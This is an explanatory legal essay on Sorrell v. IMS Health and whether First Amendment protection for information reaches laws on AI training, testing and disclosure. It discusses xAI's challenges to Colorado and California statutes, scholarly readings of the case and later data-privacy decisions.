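# Sorrell v. IMS Health, information as speech, and the regulation of AI model development

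## First Amendment terms and the AI duties in question

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont limit on the sale and use of prescription records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), it wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Companies that develop artificial intelligence create information when they compute a model from data, test it and write up the results. This raises the question of whether a law about building an AI model is a law about speech.

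xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, thinks so. In a 2026 suit against Colorado it argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", as JURIST reported in *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. A state defending such a law would rather call it an ordinary rule about a product. A good deal turns on which description a judge accepts, because the government must justify a speech law far more thoroughly than a product rule. The sentence from *Sorrell* (the information-as-speech statement, for short) gives challengers a place to start.

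### Coverage, then scrutiny

A judge decides a free speech case in two steps. The first is coverage, or whether the First Amendment applies to the regulated activity. The constitutional text does not settle this. Tsesis (2024), in *The Free Speech Clause as a Deregulatory Tool*, points out that almost every human activity involves some communication, and that the amendment does not protect conspiracy or assault just because they involve communication. If the amendment applies, the second step is scrutiny, in which the judge picks a test and asks whether the government's reasons for the law are good enough to pass it. The government therefore faces a harder test when the activity is covered, but it may still pass.

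*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows both steps and how unsettled coverage can be. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the law directly regulated expression, since it regulated corporate control and the challengers could cite no case treating such a rule as a regulation of speech. But the law effectively banned the app, which plainly burdened the expression of its 170 million American users. The Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule about non-expressive activity triggers closer review because it burdens speakers most. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the challenge, and upheld the law.

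That gap matters for AI because a rule about training also regulates something that is not obviously expression, and it affects speech later, when the finished model produces text that people read.

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that restrictions on AI raise free speech problems when they affect human speakers, writers, viewers, listeners or readers. Asking whether the machine itself has rights is therefore not much help. He considers it an open question whether people have a protected right to read what an AI produces with no human speaker behind it. He adds that speech the amendment does not protect, such as bribery, extortion or false commercial advertising, is also unprotected when it comes from an AI. These points are more useful for resolving disputes over a model's output than disputes over how a company builds the model.

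### How a law singles out speech

Once the First Amendment applies, which test a court uses depends mostly on how the government chose the law's targets. A content-based law applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed", a definition the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok*. A ban on picketing outside homes with an exception for peaceful labor picketing is content-based. A law that looks neutral is also content-based if the government adopted it because it disliked a message. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court in *Sorrell*, gave the hypothetical example of officials trying to stop a coming demonstration by passing a law that requires two years' notice for parade permits. Judges are most hostile to viewpoint-based laws, which are content-based laws that favor one side of a question.

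A speaker-based law burdens some speakers and leaves others free to say the same thing. Under the *TikTok* decision, courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law if its preference among speakers reflects a preference about content, but not if some special characteristic of the burdened speaker justifies the difference. TikTok's special characteristic was China's ability to use its control of the platform to collect Americans' data. If an AI law binds only the developers of the most powerful models, a challenger will say that the state has singled out a few speakers, and the state will answer that those developers make the models with the most dangerous capabilities.

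Three more terms come up constantly:

- Compelled speech is speech that the government requires. A law that compels a company to publish something dictates the content of what it publishes, so courts usually start by treating the law as content-based.
- Commercial speech, in the narrow sense, proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does. Some courts go wider. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has included required disclosures that give the parties to "actual or potential" transactions information about those transactions.
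- An incidental burden is an effect on speech that results from a law aimed at conduct. The *Sorrell* opinion has homely examples: a ban on race-based hiring also means taking down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and an ordinance against outdoor fires may also stop someone from burning a flag.

### The four tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and few laws pass it. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A California law that would have required children to get a parent's permission before buying or renting violent video games failed this test in 2011.

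Courts usually review restrictions on commercial speech under the Central Hudson test, named after a 1980 case between an electric utility and its New York regulator. The state's interest need only be substantial, but the law must directly advance it and be no more extensive than necessary. In 1993 the Supreme Court applied this kind of review and struck down a Cincinnati rule against newsracks holding commercial handbills.

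Central Hudson is one form of intermediate scrutiny. The other form applies to content-neutral laws, which must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The TikTok statute passed this test. When the challengers argued that China was unlikely to demand the user data, the Court replied that Congress may act on reasonable predictions of harm backed by substantial evidence. Legislators worried about future AI systems will want to use that reasoning, but they have reason for caution, since the Court relied on the national security setting and stressed that its holding was narrow.

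Zauderer review is much more lenient and applies to compelled commercial disclosures. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), the disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer to uphold a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radiation exposure from carrying a phone in a pocket.

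Rational-basis review is the easiest test for a law to pass. The law only has to be a reasonable means to a legitimate end. Courts apply this test when a law raises no free speech issue. If a city fined someone for burning leaves in the yard and they challenged the fire ordinance, a judge would review it this way and the city would almost certainly win.

(Heightened scrutiny means anything harder than rational-basis review. The *Sorrell* majority used the phrase without fixing a level, because it thought Vermont lost under the commercial speech test and under a stricter one alike.)

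The boundaries between these tests are unclear, especially for disclosure laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three positions. Some courts apply Zauderer to factual disclosures that serve a wide range of state purposes. Others treat it as an exception to Central Hudson. Some judges, and many of the companies that sue, would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising. The meaning of "uncontroversial" is also unsettled. After the phone case, courts struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, reasoning that scientists disagree about the risk. The science of AI risk is at least as contested, so a state cannot count on the lenient test merely because the disclosures it requires are factual.

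There is also a dispute about whether this framework suits economic regulation. Tsesis argues that if every content-based rule gets strict scrutiny, then labels on refrigerators, "Rx only" markings on drugs and pregnancy warnings on alcohol are all in doubt. He would have judges weigh the burden on speech against the public interest and the speaker's alternatives. The *Sorrell* majority partly answered this concern by saying that a great deal of valuable expression has an economic motive, and that consumers may care more about the free flow of commercial information than about political debate. Both concerns apply to AI laws, which regulate an industry whose product is largely text.

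### How a company makes a model

A developer first collects enormous quantities of text, images, computer code and other data, then filters and cleans it. In training, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers predicts pieces of the data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each error to improve the predictions. The resulting numbers are the model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests and adopts a certain manner. Evaluation means testing what the model can do or tends to do, including whether it has dangerous capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack. The developer then releases the model as a service or a downloadable file, often with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user types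 anything. In practice, developers don't always follow this order, and they test throughout.

### Five kinds of duty

A law can reach into this process in five ways.

1. Limits on what data may be used. Copyright is the obvious one: two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok over books allegedly pirated for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.
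2. Duties about how a model is trained. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and xAI said that this would force it to alter Grok's training, fine-tuning, system prompts and outputs, as Baker Botts recounted in *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.
3. Duties to test. The same Colorado act contained bias audit requirements, which the legislature left out when it rewrote the law in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).
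4. Duties to record or report. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how a developer assesses and manages severe risks.
5. Bans on disclosing. Vermont's law in *Sorrell* stopped pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed, or disclosing them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

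Some of these examples are less certain than others. How far copyright limits training is unsettled. A California federal judge held that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use, and the authors who lost have cited conflicting rulings in asking to appeal, as Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Colorado's duty of care never took effect, and the replacement statute, which starts on January 1, 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That duty also didn't specify how developers must train their models, though xAI argued that it could not comply without training differently.

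A ban on disclosure restricts speech and a duty to publish compels it, so disputes over those duties are mostly about the level of scrutiny. Data limits, training duties and testing duties need not require anyone to publish or withhold anything. A challenger to one of those must first show that the First Amendment covers the regulated activity, and the information-as-speech statement matters most there. *Sorrell* is an awkward precedent for that argument because Vermont's law was largely a ban on disclosure. But the law also barred drug makers from *using* the records for marketing, which a challenger could fairly compare to a limit on what a developer may do with data.

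### What a preliminary injunction ruling settles

Most rulings on AI laws so far concern preliminary injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a law while the lawsuit continues. To decide whether to grant one, a judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm in the meantime, how the hardships to each side compare, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

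A judge ruling on a preliminary injunction predicts who is likely to win, quickly and on limited evidence. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court warned against equating "likelihood of success" with "success", and said that a judge's factual findings and legal conclusions at this stage are not binding at trial. The Court followed that reasoning in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a license suspension law, but the state repealed the law before trial. The Court ruled that the drivers had not "prevailed" and so could not recover their legal fees.

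A challenger's defeat is equally provisional. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 at xAI's request, which left California free to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He wrote that evidence might yet show that summaries of training data are of little use to consumers or that the statute demands more than its purpose needs. xAI brought an as-applied challenge, which attacks the law only in its use against xAI, rather than a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all or most of its uses. Bernal therefore declined to consider difficulties that the statute might cause for other developers.

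The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only the injunction, but Sokhansanj and Arnold expect that the test the judges choose may shape how courts treat other transparency laws.

In Colorado, a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in April 2026 after xAI, the US Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The three expected that legislators might replace the act, which happened the following month. The order did not address xAI's argument that developing a model is an expressive act, or even predict whether it would succeed.

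## What Sorrell decided and how its statement about information can be read

The dispute in *Sorrell* was about pharmacy records that show which doctor prescribed which drug. Pharmacies collect this information when they fill prescriptions, both because of federal law and as a matter of business routine. Many pharmacies sold it to "data miners", firms such as IMS Health that analyzed the records and wrote reports on individual doctors' prescribing habits. The data miners leased the reports to drug manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements. The manufacturers' salespeople used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them.

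The industry calls these visits "detailing". A detailer brings samples and medical studies, answers questions, and tries to persuade the doctor to prescribe a particular drug. Visits are expensive, so companies mostly used them to promote profitable brand-name drugs that were still under patent. The trial judge found that drug manufacturers were essentially the only customers who paid for the data, and the U.S. Supreme Court later relied on that finding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), some doctors found better-targeted visits useful, while others thought that sharing their prescribing history without their consent and using it to market to them invaded their privacy.

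### What Vermont barred and what it allowed

Vermont passed its Prescription Confidentiality Law in 2007. Section 4631(d) contained three bans, which applied unless the doctor consented:

- Pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the prescribing doctor.
- Those businesses could not let anyone use the records to market a drug, which in effect stopped them from disclosing the records for marketing.
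- Drug manufacturers and marketers could not use the records for marketing.

"Marketing" included any activity used to influence a drug's sales or market share. But the law let people obtain and use the same records for health care research, for checking compliance with insurers' lists of preferred drugs, for educational messages to patients, and for law enforcement. The legislature also funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective drugs, including brand-name drugs whose patents had expired or soon would. So it appeared that a university could use a doctor's records to promote a generic drug, but a detailer could not use them to promote the brand-name version.

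In the lower courts, Vermont's lawyers said the first ban covered only sales for marketing. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, they said it covered all sales outside the listed exceptions, which made the law look more like a general privacy rule. The Court was unhappy about the change, but it assumed the new interpretation was right and still held the law unconstitutional.

The legislature had also written down its reasons for the law, finding that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was "frequently one-sided" because brand-name companies could afford expensive campaigns. Legislators usually write findings to help a law survive in court, but these findings badly hurt Vermont's case.

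### The beef jerky comparison

New Hampshire and Maine had similar laws, and the data miners had already lost there. In *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the New Hampshire law. The judges saw the data miners as businesses that gathered, refined and sold a commodity. They did not think that regulating such a business restricted speech just because its product was information instead of, say, beef jerky. They wrote that such a view "stretches the fabric of the First Amendment beyond any rational measure" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2011). Another panel of the same court followed that precedent in *IMS Health Inc. v. Mills* (2010), which concerned Maine's law.

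Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group, supported the First Circuit's decision in *1st Circuit upholds New Hampshire's ban on pharmacy datamining*, warning that a constitutional right to sell data on everyone's purchases and travel would have staggering results. In *Appeals Court Ruling Severely Undermines Speech Rights*, Friede and Bernstein (2009) complained that the lead opinion was full of rhetorical flourish and preferred the trial judge's ruling against the ban.

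The comparison to beef jerky is fair for the data trade, because buying and selling records is a business like any other. It is less convincing for the laws, because a state that regulates beef jerky is worried about what is in it, while Vermont was worried about what detailers would say once they had the records and how effective it would be.

The judges who heard the Vermont case thought the records were more like cookbooks or train schedules. The trial judge called a sale of information "simply disclosure for profit" and so treated the sales ban as a regulation of speech, but still upheld the law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Vermont, then struck it down, with one judge dissenting. The Supreme Court took the case because two appeals courts now disagreed.

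### Kennedy's opinion

Kennedy, writing for six justices, began with what the law singled out, not with whether data is speech. The law disfavored marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and drug manufacturers, who are particular speakers. Other people could get the records and use them to say other things. The legislature's findings confirmed that it wanted to make brand-name detailing less effective, so in practice the law amounted to "actual viewpoint discrimination". Vermont had not banned any sales pitch, but the U.S. Supreme Court treats a content-based burden on speech as seriously as a content-based ban, so it applied heightened scrutiny.

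Vermont replied that it was only regulating commerce. Kennedy accepted that commercial laws may burden speech incidentally, as antitrust law does when it forbids agreements to restrain trade. But he thought Vermont's burden was more than incidental because the law imposed it based on what was said and who was speaking. He quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that the Constitution "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", meaning that judges shouldn't read free-market economics into it, and added that it "does enact the First Amendment."

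Vermont next argued that it was merely controlling access to information that existed because government rules made pharmacies collect it. This argument had some support in *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), in which the Court rejected a facial challenge to a law restricting access to government-held records. Kennedy saw two differences between the cases. First, pharmacies are private, and they faced legal action if they passed the records on. Second, the data miners and drug companies were complaining about a burden on their own speech, whereas the plaintiff in *United Reporting* could win only by invoking the rights of others.

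Kennedy answered this argument by writing that the right to speak is at stake when government imposes "restraints on the way in which the information might be used". An AI developer could quote that phrase against a limit on training data, but it comes from *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), in which the Court ruled against a newspaper that wanted to publish what it had learned through a lawsuit.

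### The exact words of the statement

Kennedy did all this before reaching Vermont's argument that selling, transferring and using the records was conduct, not speech. He mentioned the beef jerky comparison and replied with the information-as-speech statement, which he presented as something the Court had already "held".

Kennedy's main source was *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had secretly recorded a telephone call about a union dispute, and a radio host who had no part in the recording played it on air. The Court protected the broadcast, reasoning that if disclosing and publishing information are not speech, it is hard to imagine what is. Kennedy also cited a case in which the Court treated information on beer labels as speech, and another in which a three-justice plurality described a credit report as speech.

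In all three cases someone was telling something to somebody else, so they support the word "dissemination" well but offer little support for "creation", the word AI developers need most. A natural argument for protecting the creation of speech along with the speech itself is that a right to publish a book would be worth little without a right to write it. But Kennedy did not make that argument or say what kinds of creation he had in mind.

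The cases also settle less about the level of scrutiny than a challenger would like. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, points out in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) that the justices in the credit report case gave the report less protection because it concerned a private matter and went to a few business subscribers. EPIC adds that the *Bartnicki* majority insisted on deciding conflicts between speech and privacy narrowly, on the facts of each case.

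Kennedy then wrote, more cautiously, that there was "a strong argument" that the prescription records were speech, because much important speech begins with facts. Vermont had asked for an exception to "the rule that information is speech", but he saw no need to consider it. The law would need heightened scrutiny even if the records were "a mere commodity", because Vermont let many speakers use them but not detailers. He compared the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying or using ink, which would restrict the magazines' speech even though ink is not speech.

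A lower court must follow a Supreme Court holding, which is a ruling on a point needed to decide the case. It need not follow a dictum, which is a remark the Court could have left out. Since Kennedy said he could decide the case without treating the records as speech, the information-as-speech statement is best understood as a dictum. EPIC, Healy in *Functional Speech* (2020), and Hans in *No Exit* (2021) all call it that. Challengers can reasonably point out that Kennedy described the statement as an existing rule from earlier cases, and that lower courts usually take the Supreme Court's considered remarks seriously even when they are not binding. But a judge who wants to treat some kind of information as a commodity can correctly say that the Court left the question open.

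Some early accounts missed this. Szoka, the president of TechFreedom, a technology policy group that had filed a brief against Vermont, announced that the Court had "unequivocally declared" that information is speech. The syllabus, a summary at the front of the official report that is not part of the opinion, could give the same impression because it repeats the statement that information is speech without the words "strong argument". Bambauer (2014), in *Is Data Speech?*, is more careful, although she would have welcomed a clear holding. She writes that Kennedy "very nearly resolved" the question before choosing narrower grounds, and she suspects that he worried about the consequences.

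Healy finds a further hint in the facts. He says the data miner planned to feed its data to an algorithm that would generate sales strategies, so the case involved speech with no human listener. If he is right, that would help an AI company whose training data is processed by a program without anyone reading it. But Kennedy's opinion does not mention an algorithm. It describes reports that detailers used to prepare for conversations with doctors, and its reasoning depends heavily on those conversations.

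### Why Vermont's reasons failed

Kennedy judged Vermont's two reasons by the more forgiving commercial speech standard, and neither passed.

Vermont's first interest was privacy. Kennedy was willing to assume that doctors want to keep their prescribing decisions confidential, but the law let pharmacies share the records with anyone for any reason except marketing. He thought the consent rule didn't help because it gave doctors a "contrived choice". They could consent and lose all control of the records, or refuse and still leave them open to speakers the state preferred. Doctors who felt harassed by detailers could decline to meet them. If detailing changed what doctors prescribed, it did so because they found it persuasive, and a state may not suppress speech for that reason.

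Vermont also wanted to cut costs and improve public health by steering doctors away from expensive new drugs. Kennedy called these goals proper but rejected the means. He wrote that the "fear that people would make bad decisions if given truthful information" cannot justify a content-based burden, particularly when the audience is trained physicians. Vermont had not argued that detailing was false or misleading. It could have paid for its own campaign to change doctors' minds.

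Kennedy then suggested that Vermont's law might have done better if it had allowed sale or disclosure only in a few narrow, well-justified circumstances, as the federal health privacy law HIPAA does. He wrote that such a statute would present "quite a different case". He added that privacy laws need not always avoid content-based rules, and that technology's ability to find and publish personal information raises serious unresolved issues.

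Defenders of privacy laws quote these passages as often as challengers quote the information-as-speech statement. They are dicta too, since no one had asked the Court to rule on HIPAA. Kennedy also didn't say why the case would be different. Such a law might escape heightened scrutiny, or it might face that scrutiny and pass. Still, it is fairly clear that drafters of an AI law need to justify every exemption on grounds unrelated to whose message the state prefers.

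### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, thought the law was an ordinary economic regulation. It neither forbade nor required anyone to say anything. It affected expression only by depriving companies of data that could help them write better sales messages. The drug industry had been heavily regulated for a century, and pharmacies had the data only because regulators made them keep it. Breyer would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's legitimate goals, and would have given those goals considerable weight.

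His main worry was how many other laws the majority's reasoning might reach. Regulators have to treat speech differently depending on its content and speaker. Electricity regulators oversee what utilities say, but only about electricity. A car dealer who obtains credit scores for customers seeking loans may not use credit data to look for new customers. A drug company may not suggest an unapproved use to a doctor, even if it has good evidence that the drug will help, but a researcher is free to tell the doctor not to use the drug that way. The government might make a cosmetics company test its claim about "cleansing grains" before advertising it, while the product's critics need not test anything they say. If such distinctions trigger heightened scrutiny, that scrutiny will apply to much of what regulators do.

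Breyer warned that the Court had at best opened "a Pandora's Box" of challenges. At worst, it was returning to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when judges struck down economic laws, such as limits on bakers' hours, because they disagreed with the policy. Kennedy replied briefly that government may sometimes restrict commercial speech by content to protect consumers, and suggested that it might defend many of Breyer's examples as ways to prevent false or misleading speech. That defense fits the cosmetics rule quite well, but it is weaker for the credit score rule, which is meant to protect privacy, not prevent deception.

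Kennedy and Breyer disagreed partly about the facts. Kennedy concluded from the statute's exceptions that almost anyone could get the records, while Breyer relied on what happened in Vermont. A pharmacy rule there already treated it as unprofessional to reveal information about patients or doctors to unauthorized people. The trial record contained no evidence that the data circulated widely or that anyone in Vermont was using individual doctors' records to promote generics. On Breyer's account, the law closed one remaining gap in a confidentiality system, and he would have upheld it under the Central Hudson test also.

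Breyer also objected that the alternative Kennedy proposed for the majority, a ban on nearly all disclosure, would have restricted more speech than the law did. Under Central Hudson, a state loses if a milder restriction would have worked. Breyer is right about the ordinary version of that test. Kennedy would presumably answer that a broad ban is at least evenhanded, and that he was more worried about government favoritism than about the total amount of information exchanged.

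### Bambauer and the right to create knowledge

On the broadest reading of *Sorrell*, a law about information is a law about speech. Bambauer gives the fullest defense of a similar view, but she limits it. An investigator can learn how fast a car was going from the streak of paint it left when it hit a barrier, but a city that repaints the barrier is not censoring anyone. She concludes that data is not automatically speech in every context, and that judges should look at why the government is regulating.

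Bambauer's test starts from a right to create knowledge. Under this test, the First Amendment applies if the state regulates information *because* it informs people. A law against theft may stop a thief from reading a stolen book, but it raises no speech issue because its purpose is to protect property. A law that required scientists to destroy automatically recorded climate data would plainly raise a speech issue, even though no person wrote the data. Bambauer adds that a law with an innocent purpose can still trigger scrutiny if it hinders inquiry too much in practice.

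She thinks that privacy laws nearly always trigger coverage under this test, because their purpose is to stop somebody from learning something about somebody else. She therefore says that data is speech "for all practical purposes" in debates about privacy. The same reasoning extends to collecting data. She sees little sense in protecting a reporter's written notes of a conversation while treating a recording of it as mere conduct.

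Her theory still lets government regulate what people do with knowledge. For example, the law can forbid a landlord to reject an applicant because of race, even though the landlord is free to notice it. She also says that legislators can compel disclosures, such as notice before recording someone. Her article is about coverage, so it doesn't settle how strict the resulting test should be.

The motive test fits the Vermont case well, because the legislature said it wanted detailers to be less persuasive and pursued that goal by limiting what they knew. But the test overstates what the Court held. Kennedy did not adopt a right to create knowledge, and he declined to decide whether the records were speech.

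Under this test, a duty to evaluate an AI model is hard to describe as an attempt to suppress knowledge, because it makes a company learn something. A ban on training a model with certain data looks more suspicious, at least if the state aims to stop users from learning what the data contains. But Bambauer's theory protects human thought, and a ban might instead concern what the model can do on its own.

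### Singling out content or speakers

On a narrower reading, the First Amendment covers restrictions on information when the government singles out what people may say with it or who may use it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which provides legal help to journalists, described the decision as applying heightened scrutiny to restrictions on data for disfavored groups or purposes.

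This reading is the closest to what Kennedy wrote. After the ink comparison, he said that Vermont had imposed a speaker- and content-based burden on protected expression, and that this was "sufficient to justify application of heightened scrutiny". That reasoning required the detailers' sales pitches to be speech, which they were, but it did not require the records to be speech. Julin (2016), one of IMS Health's lawyers in the case, writes that *Sorrell* places "formidable limits" on laws closely analogous to Vermont's. The claim is strong, but it covers a fairly small group of laws and is consistent with this reading.

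It is hard to say what counts as singling out, because every data law covers only some data. EPIC observes that HIPAA covers health information and the Video Privacy Protection Act covers viewing records, and that if legislators couldn't choose categories, they would have to regulate all data identically or not at all. If choosing a category of data is enough to count, the modest reading becomes the broad one. It stays modest if the law must also favor some speech that people make *with* the data. Kennedy's favorable remarks about HIPAA suggest the second version, since HIPAA singles out a subject. They don't prove it, because he may only have meant that HIPAA would survive scrutiny.

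The ink comparison gives AI companies an argument that does not require them to show that training is itself speech, which is the hardest question about coverage. A developer could say that data or computing power is its ink, and that the state has restricted the supply because it dislikes the models' likely output. The developer would still have to show that the state was choosing among messages or speakers, and that the model's answers are somebody's protected expression. The argument would be weak against a rule that applies to every model above a certain level of capability, but very strong if the rule exempted companies whose chatbots the legislature likes.

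### EPIC's viewpoint rule

EPIC argues for an even narrower rule. It filed its 2025 brief in a federal appeal over Daniel's Law, a New Jersey statute that lets judges, police officers and some other officials stop companies from disclosing their home addresses and telephone numbers. Data brokers argued that the law restricted their speech. EPIC replied that *Sorrell* held only that the First Amendment applies when a state limits the flow of data in order to burden a viewpoint it dislikes.

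In EPIC's account, the Court treated the prescription records as an instrument of speech, like ink or a newsrack. Information can become speech when it forms part of a larger communication, as when a brewer prints the strength of a beer on its label. But EPIC thinks that sending the price of the beer to a credit card company to complete a purchase looks more like business conduct. EPIC argues that data brokers mostly help other people speak, so a law that treats all viewpoints alike does not implicate the First Amendment when applied to them.

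Much in the opinion supports this. Kennedy found viewpoint discrimination, and near the end he returned several times to the point that Vermont was tilting a public debate. Hans reports that Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, also sees viewpoint discrimination as the real problem in the case and thinks a better-drafted law might have survived.

But EPIC claims more than the opinion supports. Kennedy said that a content- and speaker-based burden was sufficient, without requiring viewpoint discrimination. He also didn't find that the records were merely an instrument of speech. He assumed for the sake of argument that they were a commodity, which left the question undecided. Data miners were also among the winners in *Sorrell*, and Kennedy wrote that the law burdened the challengers' "own speech" without separating the data miners from the drug companies. This makes it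 harder to argue that a business selling data only facilitates others' speech.

Suppose a state bars AI developers from training models on papers about making viruses more contagious. Under Bambauer's test, a judge would ask whether the state was trying to keep people from learning what the papers say, and would probably find that the First Amendment covers the law. Under the middle reading, the developer would point out that the state chose the papers by subject, and the state would answer that it was not choosing among speakers or messages. Under EPIC's rule, the First Amendment would not cover the law, because the state has taken no side in any debate. If the law were covered, the dispute would be about whether the ban was well drawn, since preventing a pandemic is about as compelling an interest as a state could have.

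### The critics and Bambauer's replies

Richards also objects more broadly, as Hans summarizes him, that courts have never applied the First Amendment to every law that restricts words, such as securities, antitrust and sexual harassment laws. He compares this with equal protection law, where judges are suspicious only of certain kinds of discrimination, not of every distinction a legislature draws. He fears a return to *Lochner* if courts stop treating data laws as ordinary legislation.

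Bambauer answers that antitrust law forbids the agreement to fix prices and treats the words only as evidence of it. That is a good answer for price-fixing but a less satisfying one for securities law, which directly governs what companies tell investors. An AI law that requires a developer to publish safety information looks more like securities law.

Ashutosh Bhagwat, another law professor, accepts some basis for treating data as speech but is alarmed by the results. Soon after the decision, he warned that it might mean the death of privacy regulation. According to Hans, Bhagwat would have courts treat personal data as less important to democratic self-government and so apply a less demanding standard. Bambauer doubts that anyone can tell in advance which data will matter to public debate. Old temperature readings drew little interest until people began to argue about global warming, and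 individual credit reports seemed private until a mortgage crisis made lending a national issue.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Bambauer accepts that courts may apply a weaker test to data of purely private concern, though she is wary of doing so automatically. Her examples are most persuasive for large collections of data, and they don't show that the public needs to know one named person's medical history.

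She also disputes Tim Wu's argument, as she describes it, that data cannot be speech because computers have no constitutional rights. Her climate example is the natural reply, since the scientists who want to read a thermometer's measurements have rights even though the thermometer does not. Sunstein makes a similar point, that the rights that matter are those of the people who speak, listen and read.

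Hans, who directed a First Amendment clinic at Vanderbilt, agrees with Richards that privacy laws should not automatically count as content-based. Even if they do count, Hans argues, the need for privacy is now strong enough that a good law could survive strict scrutiny. Bambauer is also not very worried about strict scrutiny, and cites Adam Winkler's finding that 22% of the laws in 222 speech cases survived it, though that means nearly four in five failed.

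They disagree about which laws should survive. Bambauer would protect people's seclusion at home and the confidentiality of some relationships, but she expects parts of HIPAA and the Fair Credit Reporting Act to be struck down. One of her examples is a mother who hired an investigator to check on her daughter's fiancé and discovered that he had been lying about his past. The mother was liable under the credit reporting law because the investigator's report mentioned some of his bank accounts. Bambauer thinks the law punished the mother for sensible curiosity. Hans doubts that privacy would meaningfully survive if courts followed Bambauer's approach.

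## Laws that restrict disclosing or selling data

Bhagwat feared that *Sorrell* might end privacy regulation, while Hans expected a good privacy law to survive. Lower courts have since heard many challenges from companies that sell or publish facts about people. The information-as-speech statement should help companies most in these cases, because they are passing information to others. Judges usually accept that the First Amendment applies, but the outcome depends much more on which test they then choose.

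### Records sold to other businesses

In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), Shamara King applied for a job with the Postal Service, and a background check company sent the agency a report that included old criminal charges against her. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act bars such companies from reporting most arrests after seven years but lets them report convictions indefinitely. The company argued that the act had the same defects as Vermont's law, since it restricted the reporting of particular facts and applied only to firms that sell reports on consumers, leaving a newspaper free to print the same arrest.

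The federal trial court in Philadelphia agreed that the reports were speech but upheld the ban under the Central Hudson test. It gave the reports less protection partly because they went privately to one customer and contributed little to public debate. The act has exceptions, and exceptions in Vermont's law had badly weakened the state's defense in Sorrell. The act lets a company report an old arrest, for example, if the job pays $75,000 or more. But that exception depends on how much the employer has at stake and doesn't favor anyone's message.

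*Boelter v. Hearst Communications* (2016) was about magazine subscriber lists. A Michigan law stopped sellers of books, magazines, music and videos from telling others what a particular customer had bought. Hearst, which publishes *Good Housekeeping* and *Cosmopolitan*, sold information about its subscribers, and it cited *Sorrell* to argue for strict scrutiny. Judge Analisa Torres, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, treated the lists as commercial speech, applied *Central Hudson* and upheld the law. Unlike Vermont, Michigan banned most disclosures without the customer's permission. It also made an exception for direct marketing, as long as customers received notice and could opt out, so it would have been hard to argue that the state was trying to silence advertisers.

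In *ACA Connects v. Frey* (2020), the challengers had a better speaker-based argument. Maine required internet providers to get a customer's consent before using, selling or disclosing personal data such as browsing history and location. Google and Facebook, which collect much of the same information, faced no such rule. Trade groups for the providers said *Sorrell* forbade this kind of selective burden and asked for judgment before any evidence was presented. Judge Lance Walker refused. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the law mostly affected commercial speech, and he thought the providers had not shown that the law would fail that test. The groups dropped the suit in 2022, so no court evaluated Maine's evidence.

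Internet providers carry all of their customers' traffic, which is a reason to regulate them that is unrelated to their opinions. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court later accepted a similar justification for singling out one company.

### Facts published to everyone

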